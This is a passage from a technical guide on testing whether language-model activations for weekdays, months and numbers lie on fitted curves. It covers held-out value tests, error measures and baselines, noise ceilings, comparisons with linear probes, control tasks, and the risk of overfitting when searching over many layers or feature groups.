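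Different rounds may choose different candidates, in which case the final score measures the whole selection procedure rather than one curve. If the rounds disagree widely, say with layer 5 in one and layer 25 in another, the researcher should report that as well. The inner loop also has little data. A circle with added cos 2θ and sin 2θ terms has five coefficients per dimension, so when it is fitted to five days it passes through every point, and the noise in those points carries over into the prediction for the sixth day without being averaged out.

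The procedure produces seven errors, one for each day, but they are not independent tests because any two of the final fits share five of their six days. For the plain circle at a fixed layer, the held-out errors are the errors of the seven-day fit multiplied by 7/4. In each dimension of the activation, the errors sum to zero, and so do their products with the cosines of the days' angles and their products with the sines. These three conditions leave only four of the seven errors free to vary in each dimension. If the centroids have independent noise of equal size, the errors for two neighbouring days have a correlation of −0.56.

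A standard error calculated as if there were seven independent results would therefore be wrong. More prompts make each centroid more precise, but there are still only seven days. Months are better, with twelve errors and nine free numbers per dimension, and a century of years has eight interior decades to hold out. Repeating the weekday test in another model shows whether the result is specific to the first model, but it still tests the same seven days, which both models probably learned from similar text.

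## Scoring where the held-out value lands

Leaving Wednesday out tests both the forward map and the inverse map. Each map needs its own score because one can be accurate when the other isn't.

In *Decoding and reconstructing color from responses in human visual cortex*, Brouwer and Heeger (2009) found this difference in brain scans of people viewing colours. They compared an ordinary classifier with a forward model, which predicts the brain's response from the colour. The two identified colours about equally well, but only the forward model could reliably reconstruct colours that were not in its training data.

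### Forward error, inverse error and off-manifold residual

The forward error is the distance between the held-out centroid μ(z*) and its predicted position:

E = ‖μ(z*) − φ̂(z*)‖

Activations differ in scale between models and layers, so it helps to divide this distance by the radius of the fitted ring. All distances below are in units of that radius.

The inverse error is the difference between the estimated coordinate and the true one. For an angle, it has to be the shorter way round:

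error = min(|θ̂ − θ|, 360° − |θ̂ − θ|)

If the inverse map gives 3 degrees for Sunday, whose true angle is 309 degrees, the error is 54 degrees, measured the shorter way around the circle. Random guesses would have an average error of 90 degrees. The estimate is closest to the right day if the error is below about 26 degrees.

*Prior Expectations of Motion Direction Modulate Early Sensory Processing* inverts a forward map to estimate the direction of moving dots from magnetic recordings of the brain. One reason it gives for this method is that the estimate is a continuous angle, which can reveal small biases that a choice among a few categories might hide.

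But the inverse map would also give 103 degrees for a Wednesday centroid half a radius above the plane of the ring. The off-manifold residual, d, measures this error as the distance from the centroid to the nearest point of the fitted manifold, whatever that point's coordinate.

For a circle of radius one, the three measures fit together exactly. Suppose the centroid is at height h above the plane, its projection onto the plane is at distance r from the centre, and its angle is wrong by δ. Then

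d² = (r − 1)² + h²

E² = d² + 4r sin²(δ/2)

The forward error therefore includes both distance from the curve and error in position along it. The Wednesday centroid half a radius above the plane has a forward error of 0.50 and no angle error. If the centroid were instead exactly where the fit puts Thursday, its residual would be zero, its angle error 51 degrees and its forward error 0.87. These two failures would call for different changes to the fit, but the forward error alone doesn't distinguish them.

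Reporting r and h separately is also worthwhile. Gupta and colleagues found that the regions where steering affects the model's behaviour least extend outwards from the weekday ring like seven spokes, one for each day. An activation at Wednesday's angle but outside the ring may therefore still work as Wednesday, despite its large residual.

Results should include the typical residual of the individual activations alongside the centroid's, because a centroid can hide separate groups of activations, as *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) also notes.

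### Three baselines on a circle

A forward error of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing the errors of simpler predictions. One such prediction is the mean of all the fitted centroids, which ignores the held-out value. Another is the nearest fitted centroid, which uses only the held-out value's closest neighbour. A third is the average of the two neighbouring centroids, which is equivalent to joining the centroids with straight segments instead of a curve.

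On a perfect circle of radius one, these errors follow from the spacing. Turn the circle so that the missing value is at (1, 0), with its neighbours at angles θ and −θ. Their average is

½[(cos θ, sin θ) + (cos θ, −sin θ)] = (cos θ, 0)

This point has the correct angle but a radius of only cos θ, so it lies 1 − cos θ from the held-out centroid. The nearest fitted centroid is 2 sin(θ/2) from it. With one value missing from a cycle of N, the overall mean is N/(N − 1) from the held-out centroid, because the remaining centroids average to a point slightly past the centre, on the opposite side.

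| What is missing | θ | Overall mean | Nearest centroid | Average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weekday | 51.4° | 1.167 | 0.868 | 0.377 |
| One month | 30° | 1.091 | 0.518 | 0.134 |
| One number in a cycle of 100 | 3.6° | 1.010 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
| 25 consecutive numbers in the same cycle, scored at the middle one | 46.8° | 1.300 | 0.794 | 0.315 |

For small angles, 1 − cos θ is close to θ²/2 (with θ in radians), so halving the spacing cuts the straight segment's error to about a quarter. The circle and the segment differ clearly when one weekday is held out but almost not at all when one number is, however well the circle predicts that number. Holding out 25 numbers in a row brings the difference back to nearly the weekday level.

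Real centroids won't form a perfect circle, so the researcher should compute all three baselines from the fitted centroids. A generic smooth curve is another useful baseline. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared six named shapes, including a circle and a helix, with a cubic polynomial for concepts in two-digit arithmetic. They accepted a named shape only if the data were about 150 times as probable under that shape as under the cubic, and they set a higher threshold for concepts with six or fewer values. For weekdays, however, a cubic in the day number is too weak a baseline, because it isn't constrained to join Sunday back to Monday.

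### R², retrieval and rank correlation

Researchers often combine the results for several held-out values into one number. Held-out R² does this for the forward error:

R² = 1 − Σ‖μ(z) − φ̂₋(z)‖² / Σ‖μ(z) − m₋‖²

The sums run over the held-out values. For each one, φ̂₋ is the forward map fitted without that value, and m₋ is the mean of the centroids used in the fit. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting m₋, and a negative score is worse than predicting m₋.

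R² can be high even if the prediction doesn't use the curve. On a perfect circle, predicting the held-out value as the average of its two neighbours gives an R² of 0.90 for weekdays and 0.985 for months. The score also depends on which mean is the baseline. Including the held-out day in that mean makes the baseline more accurate, which lowers the weekday score from 0.90 to 0.86.

Computing the error on individual activations makes different shapes even harder to tell apart. Kumar and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation over arithmetic problems. At least 30 problems shared each concept value, so this held out problems rather than values. Their strictest grade allowed a shape's mean squared error to exceed that of the best alternative by at most 10%. If activations scatter around each month's centroid by half the circle's radius in each of two directions, predicting from the neighbours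 raises the mean squared error by less than 4%, so the straight segments would pass.

Top-1 retrieval is the share of held-out values whose predicted point is closer to the right centroid than to any other candidate. The size of a miss doesn't affect the score as long as the right centroid is still the closest. On the weekday circle, the average of Tuesday and Thursday is 0.38 from Wednesday and 0.78 from both Tuesday and Thursday, so it retrieves Wednesday correctly. This means a perfect retrieval score can't show that the days lie on a circle.

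Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, used retrieval on unseen numbers. They gave the model Gemma4-12B-it additions and subtractions, as text or as an image. In each of the four conditions, they found a 13-dimensional subspace that encodes the result but doesn't overlap with the directions that determine the next digit. They fitted a rotation and rescaling from one condition's subspace to another's using 80 of the 100 possible results, then applied it to the other 20.

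Of the 20 results, the correct one was nearest to the mapped point in 75.5% of cases, against 5% by chance, and among the nearest five in 98.8%. Random subspaces of the same size that also avoided the digit directions reached 38.3%, while shuffling the labels reduced the score to 5.2%. Because a random subspace can achieve much of the accuracy, 38.3% is a more demanding baseline than 5%.

This was an easier test than predicting a position from a coordinate alone, because the map for 52 started from the model's representation of 52 in another condition. Juan and colleagues had also used all the results to train the original subspaces, so they held out the 20 values only from the fit between conditions. The spacing of the candidates made the test easier too. They were 20 results out of 100, five apart on average, so the closest wrong answers, such as 51 and 53, were usually not among the options.

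Rank correlation measures whether the estimated coordinates are in the right order. It ignores their spacing and any constant error, so it could not distinguish the two spacings for GPT-2's years. When each value is held out in turn, a fit that has learned very little can also score well below zero. For example, if each held-out year is predicted as the mean of the remaining years, the later the year, the earlier its prediction, and the rank correlation is exactly −1.

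Juan and colleagues also used rank correlation to test whether two conditions order the distances between pairs of held-out results alike. The correlation was 0.765 in the 13-dimensional subspaces and 0.545 in the random ones. When they kept the full 22-dimensional representation and removed only the digit directions, the correlation rose only slightly, to 0.808, but top-1 retrieval rose from 75.5% to 98.1%. Two representations can therefore order distances in nearly the same way and still differ greatly in how precisely they identify a value.

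For cyclic concepts, Kumar and colleagues used a circular correlation between the fitted angles and the true ones. The usual versions of this measure ignore a constant rotation, and taking the absolute value, as they did, ignores the direction of travel too. If every estimate were 90 degrees ahead, the correlation would be perfect and the average circular error would be as bad as guessing. (Stress, which depends only on the distances between points, has the same blind spots.)

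### The noise ceiling

The Wednesday centroid is an average over a limited number of prompts, so even a perfect forward map would miss it by some distance. The noise ceiling is the best score we could expect from such a map.

To estimate it, the researcher splits the Wednesday prompts randomly into two equal halves and computes a centroid for each. A half-centroid has twice the noise variance of the full centroid, since it averages half as many prompts. The difference between two half-centroids therefore has four times the noise variance of the full centroid. A perfect map should miss the full centroid by about

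½‖μ_A − μ_B‖

where μ_A and μ_B are the half-centroids. One split can be misleading, so the researcher repeats this with many random splits, averages the squared distances and takes the square root. If the half-centroids are typically 0.3 apart, a forward error of 0.15 is as good as the data allow. There is also a shortcut, which is to divide the variance of the individual activations around their centroid by the number of prompts. Averaged over every possible split, the squared version of the halving formula gives exactly the same number.

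Brain researchers usually express the ceiling as a correlation. *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* (2025) used a typical method, with 80 recordings for each test image. It scored a model's predictions against the average of 40 recordings, and correlated that average with the average of the other 40 to get a lower estimate of the ceiling. It repeated this procedure with 100 random splits.

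*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) examines several such methods mathematically. If the two half-averages have a correlation of r, then 2r/(1 + r) estimates the reliability of the full average. This is the ceiling for R², and its square root is the ceiling for a correlation. Confusing the two ceilings, which the paper describes as a common mistake, makes models look better than they are. With r = 0.8, the ceilings are 0.89 for R² and 0.94 for a correlation. A model with a correlation of 0.90 has reached 95% of the correlation ceiling, but dividing by the R² ceiling would give 101%.

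Their analysis also shows when the estimate is wrong. Noise shared between recordings counts as signal and makes the ceiling too high. If the underlying response differs between recordings, the usual methods put the ceiling for averaged data too low, though the error shrinks with more recordings.

Both problems can arise with prompts. A language model gives the same activation every time it processes the same prompt, so all the "noise" comes from differences in wording. If the two halves contain near-copies of the same sentences, they will agree too well. All prompts from the same template should therefore go into the same half. This kind of split is impossible with only one template, as in the age prompts of Bhalla and colleagues.

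If the prompts are matched, so that every day appears in the same 20 templates, each template shifts all seven days together. These shifts cancel when Wednesday is predicted from the other days, but not when two halves of the Wednesday prompts with different templates are compared, so a good fit could appear to beat the ceiling. Subtracting from each half the mean of the other six days in the same templates largely removes the problem.

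The fitted curve is also noisy, because it is fitted to noisy centroids. If all the centroids have independent noise of the same size, a circle of exactly the right shape has an expected squared error N/(N − 3) times that of a perfect map. This ratio is 7/4 for weekdays and 4/3 for months, so even a correct fit should usually score below the ceiling.

### How many prompts each test needs

The noise determines whether a test can tell a circle from straight segments. Suppose activations scatter around their centroid with a standard deviation σ in the direction of the centre, and every value has n prompts. The held-out centroid then has a variance of σ²/n in that direction, and the average of its two neighbours has half as much. The distance between them has a standard error of

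σ√(1.5/n)

If the circle is right, this distance should be 1 − cos θ. If the segment is right, it should be zero. Requiring the two expectations to be three standard errors apart gives

n = 13.5σ² / (1 − cos θ)²

With a cut-off halfway between them, the researcher would choose the wrong shape about 7% of the time.

A scatter of σ = 0.5, or half a radius, is close to what Gupta and colleagues found in ordinary web text, if the scatter there was equal in both directions of the weekday plane. At this scatter, testing one held-out weekday takes 24 prompts per day, and testing one held-out month takes about 190 per month. Testing one held-out number in a cycle of 100 takes about 870,000 prompts per number, but if 25 consecutive numbers are held out, testing the middle one takes only 34 per number. Halving the scatter, for example with matched prompts, would cut all these prompt counts to a quarter.

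The tests with one missing weekday, month or number therefore differ greatly in their power to distinguish a circle from a chain of straight segments. The weekday test needs only a few dozen prompts for each weekday, which are easy to write, but no realistic set of prompts would settle the question with a single missing number.

Passing the weekday test rules out the straight segment, but not other smooth curves. The periodic spline's prediction for Wednesday lies inside the circle by only about 5% of the radius, so distinguishing the spline from the circle by the same standard would take more than 2,000 prompts per weekday.

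These figures also assume that the researcher measures the difference along the line joining the two predictions. The plain forward error includes noise from every direction. If the activations scattered by half a radius in each of 100 directions, the centroid of 24 prompts would be about one radius from its true position, far more than the 0.377 being tested. That noise adds to the error of both predictions, and projecting the centroid onto the line between the predictions removes most of the noise.

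### A constructed example with months

The following table shows the scores when April is held out from a circle of months. The data are artificial and don't come from a language model. The twelve true centroids lie evenly on a circle of radius one in a 10-dimensional space, and each month has 200 prompts that scatter by 0.5 in every direction. The entries are typical (root-mean-square) errors calculated from these assumptions, and R² compares the mean squared errors. The angle error is the angle between the prediction and the April centroid, as seen from the true centre.

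| Prediction for April (constructed data) | Forward error | Held-out R² | Angle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the other 11 months | 1.10 | 0 | not meaningful |
| March centroid | 0.54 | 0.76 | 30° |
| Average of March and May | 0.19 | 0.97 | 2.6° |
| Circle fitted to 11 months | 0.13 | 0.986 | 2.3° |
| True position of April (noise ceiling) | 0.11 | 0.990 | 2.0° |

The average of March and May scores almost as well as the circle on R² and on the angle, even though it lies 0.134 inside the true circle. All the predictions except the mean and the March centroid would also usually retrieve April correctly. The forward errors separate the circle from the straight segment more clearly, and the circle comes close to the ceiling. The circle's off-manifold residual is about 0.12, nearly all of its forward error, because nine of the ten noise directions move the April centroid off the curve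 rather than along it.

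## Comparing the result with linear probe accuracy

Much of the evidence that language models represent dates, numbers and places comes from linear probes, which are linear classifiers or regressions trained to predict a label from activations. A high score shows that some linear function of the activation predicts the label. But different arrangements of the concept values can produce the same score, including some with no curve. A probe can also score badly when the values lie exactly on a curve.

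### What a probe predicts for an unseen value

A weekday classifier has a separate set of weights for each day and picks the day with the highest score. Nothing ties the weights for Wednesday to those for Tuesday or Thursday. If the training data contain no Wednesdays, the classifier either has no output for Wednesday or has one whose score training has only lowered, so it will assign Wednesday activations to other days. Its accuracy can therefore be measured only on held-out prompts about days it was trained on, and a lookup table would also pass that test.

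A regression does make predictions for unseen values. A probe for years computes w·x + b, and it can use the same w and b for an activation from 1954 even if the training data skipped that year. However, the regression constrains the activations in only one direction. Moving an activation at right angles to w doesn't change the prediction, and a space of 4,096 dimensions has 4,095 independent such directions. In those directions, the years could follow a spiral or have no order at all. A circular probe, which predicts a cosine and a sine, constrains two directions and leaves 4,094 free.

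### Seven centroids with no circle

Suppose the days of the week are stored as a lookup table, where each day has its own direction in activation space, at right angles to the other six, and its centroid lies at distance one along that direction. All pairs of days are then equally far apart, so Monday is no closer to Tuesday than to Friday, and the days don't form a circle.

A circular probe nevertheless fits all seven days exactly. If e_k is the unit vector for day k and θ_k is the day's angle, the weights

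w = Σ cos θ_k e_k

give w·e_k = cos θ_k for every day, and the same formula with sines gives the other output. The probe will also score well on new prompts, provided their activations stay near the centroids.

Now leave out Wednesday and fit the probe to the other six days, with an intercept b. Many sets of weights fit these days exactly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest norm, which ridge regression approaches as its penalty shrinks. The weight along Wednesday's direction has no effect on the other six days, so the smallest solution sets it to zero, and the output for Wednesday is just b. Each other day's weight is its target minus b. The sum of the squares of these weights is smallest when b is the mean of the six targets. Since all seven targets add up to zero,

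b = −y_W / 6

where y_W is the correct target for Wednesday. The probe therefore puts Wednesday at 283 degrees instead of 103, exactly opposite its true position and at a sixth of the radius. A ridge penalty of any size gives the same answer, as long as it doesn't apply to the intercept. The result is also the same for every other day, so the average error is 180 degrees, twice that of random guessing. A short output pointing the wrong way is what a lookup table produces, and it doesn't mean that the model has the week backwards.

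The forward map also fails here. A plain circle fitted to the other six centroids is 1.32 away from the Wednesday centroid at the predicted point, while the mean of those six is 1.08 away, so the held-out R² is −0.5.

Real centroids may well combine a ring with a part specific to each day, such as the word's identity. The table compares three constructed cases, none from a language model. In the mixed case, the ring's radius is half the length of the part specific to each day.

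| Centroids | Probe error on fitted days | Angle error on held-out day | Length of probe output | Held-out R² of forward map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ring | 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ring plus a separate direction for each day | 0 | 0° | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Separate directions only | 0 | 180° | 0.17 | −0.50 |

The error on the fitted days is the same in all three cases. The held-out angle can be used to identify the lookup table, but not the mixed case, where the probe gets the angle exactly right even though the forward map does worse than predicting the mean. The angle is right whenever the ring's radius is more than 0.27 times the length of the part specific to each day. At that threshold, the ring accounts for only about 8% of the variance between centroids. A linear probe that passes a value hold-out is therefore good evidence that the activations contain a circle, but the circle may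 account for only a small part of how they differ.

### Low accuracy with a small coordinate error

Classification accuracy can also make a good coordinate look bad. For example, the years of the twentieth century might lie exactly on a curve, while the rest of each text moves the activation along the curve by a random amount, with a standard deviation of three years. Choosing the nearest year would then be right only 13% of the time, because the shift has to be less than half a year. But the average error would be 2.4 years, and R² would be 0.99. The mean of 100 activations from one year would typically be 0.3 years out, so a fitted curve could predict held-out centroids almost perfectly.

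Accuracy depends on how finely the researcher divides the range. With the same activations, a classifier that predicts the decade would be right about 76% of the time. The classifier that Gurnee and colleagues trained on character counts had a typical error of 5 characters out of 150, so if the errors were roughly normal, it would have given the exact count only about 8% of the time.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues) found a related mismatch in how models represent numbers. Transformers, two kinds of recurrent network and classical word embeddings all learned features with periods of 2, 5 and 10. But only some of the models had features from which a linear classifier could read a number's remainder after division by the period, such as its last digit for period 10. The two measures can disagree because a spectral peak at period 10 depends only on the average vector for each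 last digit, while classification also depends on how widely individual numbers scatter around those averages.

### Linear and sinusoidal probes for numbers

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how precisely models represent numbers, depending on which probe they used. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* used 9,000 addition questions, 1,000 for each number length from 2 to 10 digits. Its ridge regressions predicted log₂ of a number from activations in LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. On test questions, the correlation and R² were high at every layer, but fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number. Small nonlinear probes did not clearly do better.

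A high R² is weak evidence of precise predictions over such a wide range. If the questions sample the numbers of each length evenly, a prediction based only on how many digits a number has will reach an R² of about 0.99, even though it is typically off by a factor of 1.8. If errors are roughly normal, R² must be above 0.99999 for half of the predictions to be within 1% of the true value. The layer 0 probe for LLaMA-2-7B mostly followed the length of the number, but by layer 10 the predictions were much closer to the true values.

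The low precision could mean that the models store numbers imprecisely, or that linear regression is the wrong tool for reading them. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) argue that the regression is the problem. They studied models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which have a single token for every integer from 0 to 999. They probed the input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for its tokens before the first layer. Each model has only one such vector per number, so testing on new vectors means testing on new numbers. They divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested each group with probes trained without it.

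They compared four probes. Two were regressions, one on the number itself and one on a logarithmic scale. The other two scored every integer from 0 to 999 and chose the highest. In the sinusoidal version, the score of integer i for an embedding x is

score(i) = (W_out s(i)) · (W_in x)

where s(i) is a fixed list of sines and cosines of i at different frequencies. The learned matrices W_in and W_out map the embedding and the list into the same 100 dimensions. Like an ordinary classifier, this probe has a weight vector for each number, but a formula supplies the vector, so 47 has one even if the training data left 47 out. The binary version works in the same way, with the binary digits of i in place of the waves.

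The sinusoidal probe consistently did better than the other three and was close to perfect for most models. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, an accuracy of 99.6%. Two of the four mistakes are at the ends of the range, where the probe has training numbers on only one side. As a check, Kadlčík and colleagues ran the probes on random vectors and on embeddings in shuffled order, and the accuracy fell to zero.

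They conclude that their results contradict the claim that models encode numbers linearly. But the sinusoidal probe is also linear in the embedding, since it only multiplies x by a matrix. The main difference is that the regression uses one direction and the sinusoidal probe uses up to 100. Identifying a number from one direction requires a projection accurate to half a unit in 1,000. A circle with period 10 gives the last digit if its angle is accurate to 18 degrees, and slower waves can then give the rest with less precision than they would need alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix has the same advantage. One direction can therefore encode a number's size, as the linear probes suggest, while other directions hold most of the information about exactly which number it is.

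This test does hold out values, but it is as easy as the one Kantamneni and Tegmark used for the helix, because the held-out numbers are scattered over the whole range.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its sinusoidal probe had low accuracy and its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern, but it got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that a model lacks precise representations of numbers, because the embeddings may store them in a form that the probe's formula doesn't fit. Kadlčík and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where researchers already know the structure.

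Input embeddings contain no context, so they can't show how a sentence changes a number's representation. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) probes activations from every layer of six models, using natural text about times, arithmetic, medicine and cooking. It uses different numbers in the training, validation and test sets. It tests a second sinusoidal probe that learns the frequency, phase and amplitude of each wave.

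Both sinusoidal probes were over 80% accurate in all but two cases and over 90% accurate in most. The weak results were mainly at the first and last layers. In another test, Štefánik and colleagues trained probes on all layers except one and tested them on the excluded layer, again with new numbers. Accuracy was close to 100% at the intermediate layers of all six models.

In a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, probes trained on natural text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on the arithmetic prompts did not work on natural text. A researcher who fits a curve to activations from templates should therefore also test it on ordinary sentences, even if the curve passed a test on held-out values within the templates.

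### Control tasks

Concern about what probes can learn by themselves goes back to earlier work on grammar. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. They defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

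"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which gave researchers a reason to prefer simple probes.

Regression needs a version based on error. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets, trains the probe again, repeats this ten times, and reports

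1 − (error on the real targets) / (mean error on the shuffled targets)

A value of 1 means no error, and 0 means no improvement on the shuffled targets.

A control that shuffles all the labels can be too easy to beat. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* instead used a random number with as many digits as the real one, so the control probe could still learn the length. Errors were still lower on the real numbers, which means the probes had found more than length. Similarly, one control in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among activations at the same position in a chain of reasoning, so a probe can't beat it by using position alone.

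Researchers still use selectivity, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the property. A low value is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper supported the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation can't contain random labels. But if each word always has the same random tag, any activation that identifies the word also determines the tag.

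Weekdays have the same problem in an extreme form. A linear probe can fit seven centroids in general position to any angles, so the control score is as good as the real one whether or not the centroids include a ring. The control would be informative only if the centroids lay in a plane, where a linear probe would explain on average only a third of the variance in randomly reassigned targets. Combining the control with a value hold-out avoids this problem, because fitting six days exactly doesn't determine the prediction for the seventh. Kadlčík and colleagues did this by testing shuffled embeddings on unseen numbers.

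### Directions that the model doesn't use

A probe can pass all these tests by reading information that the model never uses. *When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) studied language models answering questions about durations between calendar dates. A circular probe recovered the day of the year from the activations at one layer, but deleting the probe's direction from the activations did not change the model's answers.

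At the same layer, they used distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace by swapping its contents between prompts and checking whether the answer changes as expected. Deleting the four-dimensional subspace it found made the model's performance collapse. They then measured the angle between the probe's subspace and this one, which they call the readout-mediator angle. They could not distinguish it from the angle between two random subspaces. In many dimensions, random subspaces are almost at right angles. For example, a random direction in a 2,048-dimensional space is typically about 87 or 88 degrees from a four-dimensional subspace.

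Fadnavis and colleagues also traced part of the computation. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, bring in month-level context at offsets of about 30 and 61 days. Later parts of the network then convert dates into durations. The difference between what the probe found and the mechanism the model used appeared in two model families, at four sizes from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Preliminary evidence suggests it also appears in spatial and arithmetic tasks.

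The result clearly counts against treating a probe's direction as the one the model uses, but it is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the circle. As with the Manifold Probe, regression weights needn't point in the direction that activations move, because they also cancel noise. For example, an activation might have two coordinates, where the first is the date signal plus noise and the second is a tenth of the same noise. Subtracting ten times the second coordinate from the first recovers the date exactly. The weights, (1, −10), are at 84 degrees to the axis along which the date moves the activation. Deleting their direction reduces the date's effect on the first coordinate by only 1%, so it would barely affect a model that uses the first coordinate.

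The vectors a and b of a fitted forward map do point in the directions the activations move. Measuring their angles to the four-dimensional subspace and deleting the plane they span would test more directly whether the model uses the circle. *When and How Long?* also provides some evidence for the stronger reading. It compared SAE features aligned with each subspace and found that the two sets represented different concepts and had almost no overlap in their causal effects.

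*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) trains probes for birth year on 8,000 prompts in Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had already found directions that change the model's answer. A usable direction therefore exists, so if a probe's direction fails to change the answer, the problem is the probe. The paper's explanation is that training probes without regularisation tends to produce directions that don't work for steering. In the two-coordinate example, a penalty on large weights moves the solution away from (1, −10) and towards (1, 0), as expected.

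There is some evidence that models use the structure in number representations. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* reports that adding the probe's direction for the answer to six consecutive layers of Mistral-7B made the answer larger in up to 73% of sums. This test did not measure whether the answer rose by the right amount. Kadlčík and colleagues took the four embeddings that their probe had misread in the Llama 3 model and changed them to fit the wave pattern. The model's error rate on problems involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. The improvement suggests that the model relies on the pattern, but four numbers are a small sample.

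A value hold-out can't replace such interventions. If dates form a perfect circle in the plane that a probe reads, a circle fitted to eleven months will predict the twelfth, whether or not any later layer uses that plane. The hold-out only tests where the activations lie, so to find out whether the model uses their position, a researcher has to change it and measure the effect on the model's answers.

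## Ruling out overfitting

A formula can score well on a held-out value even if the proposed shape is wrong. The formula may have enough free coefficients to fit almost any data, or the researcher may have tried so many layers and feature groups that one was likely to score well by chance. If neighbouring values have similar activations, many smooth curves will also predict a missing value well.

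### What a shape explains by chance

A linear projection can send seven centroids in general position to any seven points in a plane, so a perfect ring in a projection fitted to labels is not evidence that the centroids form a ring. A forward map has less freedom, which can be measured by counting its vectors. An ellipse has three vectors, a, b and c. A helix with a constant, a linear term and four periods has ten, but one of them has no effect at whole numbers.

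Suppose the centroids form a lookup table, with every pair equally far apart and no order at all. A shape with p working vectors, one of them the constant, then explains (p − 1)/(N − 1) of the variance between N centroids, whatever order the researcher puts them in:

| Shape | Working vectors | 7 weekdays | 12 months | 100 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 3 | 33% | 18% | 2% |
| Helix with four periods | 9 | 100% | 73% | 8% |

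An R² of 0.7 for this helix would therefore be no better than chance on twelve months, but far above chance on 100 numbers. Testing the fit on held-out values removes the advantage. On the same lookup table, the ellipse has a held-out R² of −0.50 for weekdays, −0.22 for months and −0.02 for numbers, and the helix has about −0.09 for numbers.

Inverse maps have a similar problem. The circular probe of Engels and colleagues reads five principal components. If a researcher fits such a probe to seven centroids and assigns the days to angles at random, it will explain, on average, five-sixths of the variance in the targets.

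### The number of possible orders

N items can be ordered around a ring in (N − 1)!/2 ways, which gives 360 orders for the seven days and 19,958,400 for the twelve months. A random arrangement of the days therefore has a 1 in 360 chance of being in calendar order.

One chance in 360 sounds small, but it applies to a single plane chosen in advance. If a researcher looks at m independent planes, the chance that at least one shows calendar order is

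1 − (359/360)^m

With 250 planes this is already about 50%, and with 1,000 it is 94%. Such a search is easy to do without noticing. Five principal components give ten pairs to plot, and a model with 32 layers then has 320 planes, enough for a 59% chance if they were independent. (They aren't, because neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure is lower.)

Seven other orders differ from the calendar order only by a swap of two neighbouring days. If the researcher also accepts these as "nearly a ring", the chance that one plane matches by luck rises from 1 in 360 to 1 in 45, and the chance that at least one of 100 independent planes matches is 89%.

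When the same method finds both weekdays and months in order, the months are the better evidence because they are much less likely to fall in order by chance. A search over 1,000 independent planes would find the months in calendar order by luck about once in 20,000 searches. A search would have to cover roughly a million planes to have a 5% chance of finding that order by luck.

### Searching over layers, feature groups and shapes

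Most studies use a score rather than an exact order, but the effect is the same. Picking the best of 32 equally good layers can raise the score by about two standard deviations through luck. Trying seven shapes at three token positions on each layer makes 672 combinations and can raise the gain to about three standard deviations. If a report gives only the best score, readers can't tell how much of it could be due to luck.

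Feature groups add far more choices. An SAE with 32,768 features contains almost six trillion different sets of three. Most of those features are inactive on any prompt about weekdays, but even 50 active ones give 19,600 sets, compared with 360 orders of the days. A researcher who uses labels to pick the three features with the clearest ring has therefore searched many sets before fitting anything.

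*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* reports that its search covered more than sixty thousand fitted manifolds. Its shuffled-label control tests only the shape that scored best on the real labels, so it doesn't show how well the best of all seven shapes would score on shuffled labels.

The published control scores suggest that this matters for some concepts. On shuffled labels, circles scored between 0.81 and 1.00, and logarithmic lines between 0.24 and 0.52, so a search on meaningless labels would tend to choose a circle over a line. This difference doesn't matter for durations, where the real scores are near 3. But for times of day in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the circle scored about 1.04 on the real labels and 0.98 on the shuffled ones, so the real labels have almost no advantage even without a new search.

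### Arcs from similarity alone

The calculations so far assume that the values are in random order when the proposed shape is absent. But if activations are merely more similar for nearby values, PCA usually puts the values in order along an arc or a loop. Statisticians call the arc a horseshoe.

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied how 401 members of the 2005 US House of Representatives voted in 669 votes. They measured the distance between any two members as the share of votes on which the two disagreed. They then transformed each distance d into 1 − exp(−d), which makes large distances count for less, and used multidimensional scaling to plot the members in three dimensions. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

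To explain this, Diaconis and colleagues imagined politicians spaced evenly along a line from left to right, with each bill dividing the line at a random point. The chance that two politicians disagree then equals the distance between them. Scaling those distances would produce a straight line. It produces a horseshoe when the distances level off, so that a politician on the far left is not much further from the far right than from the centre.

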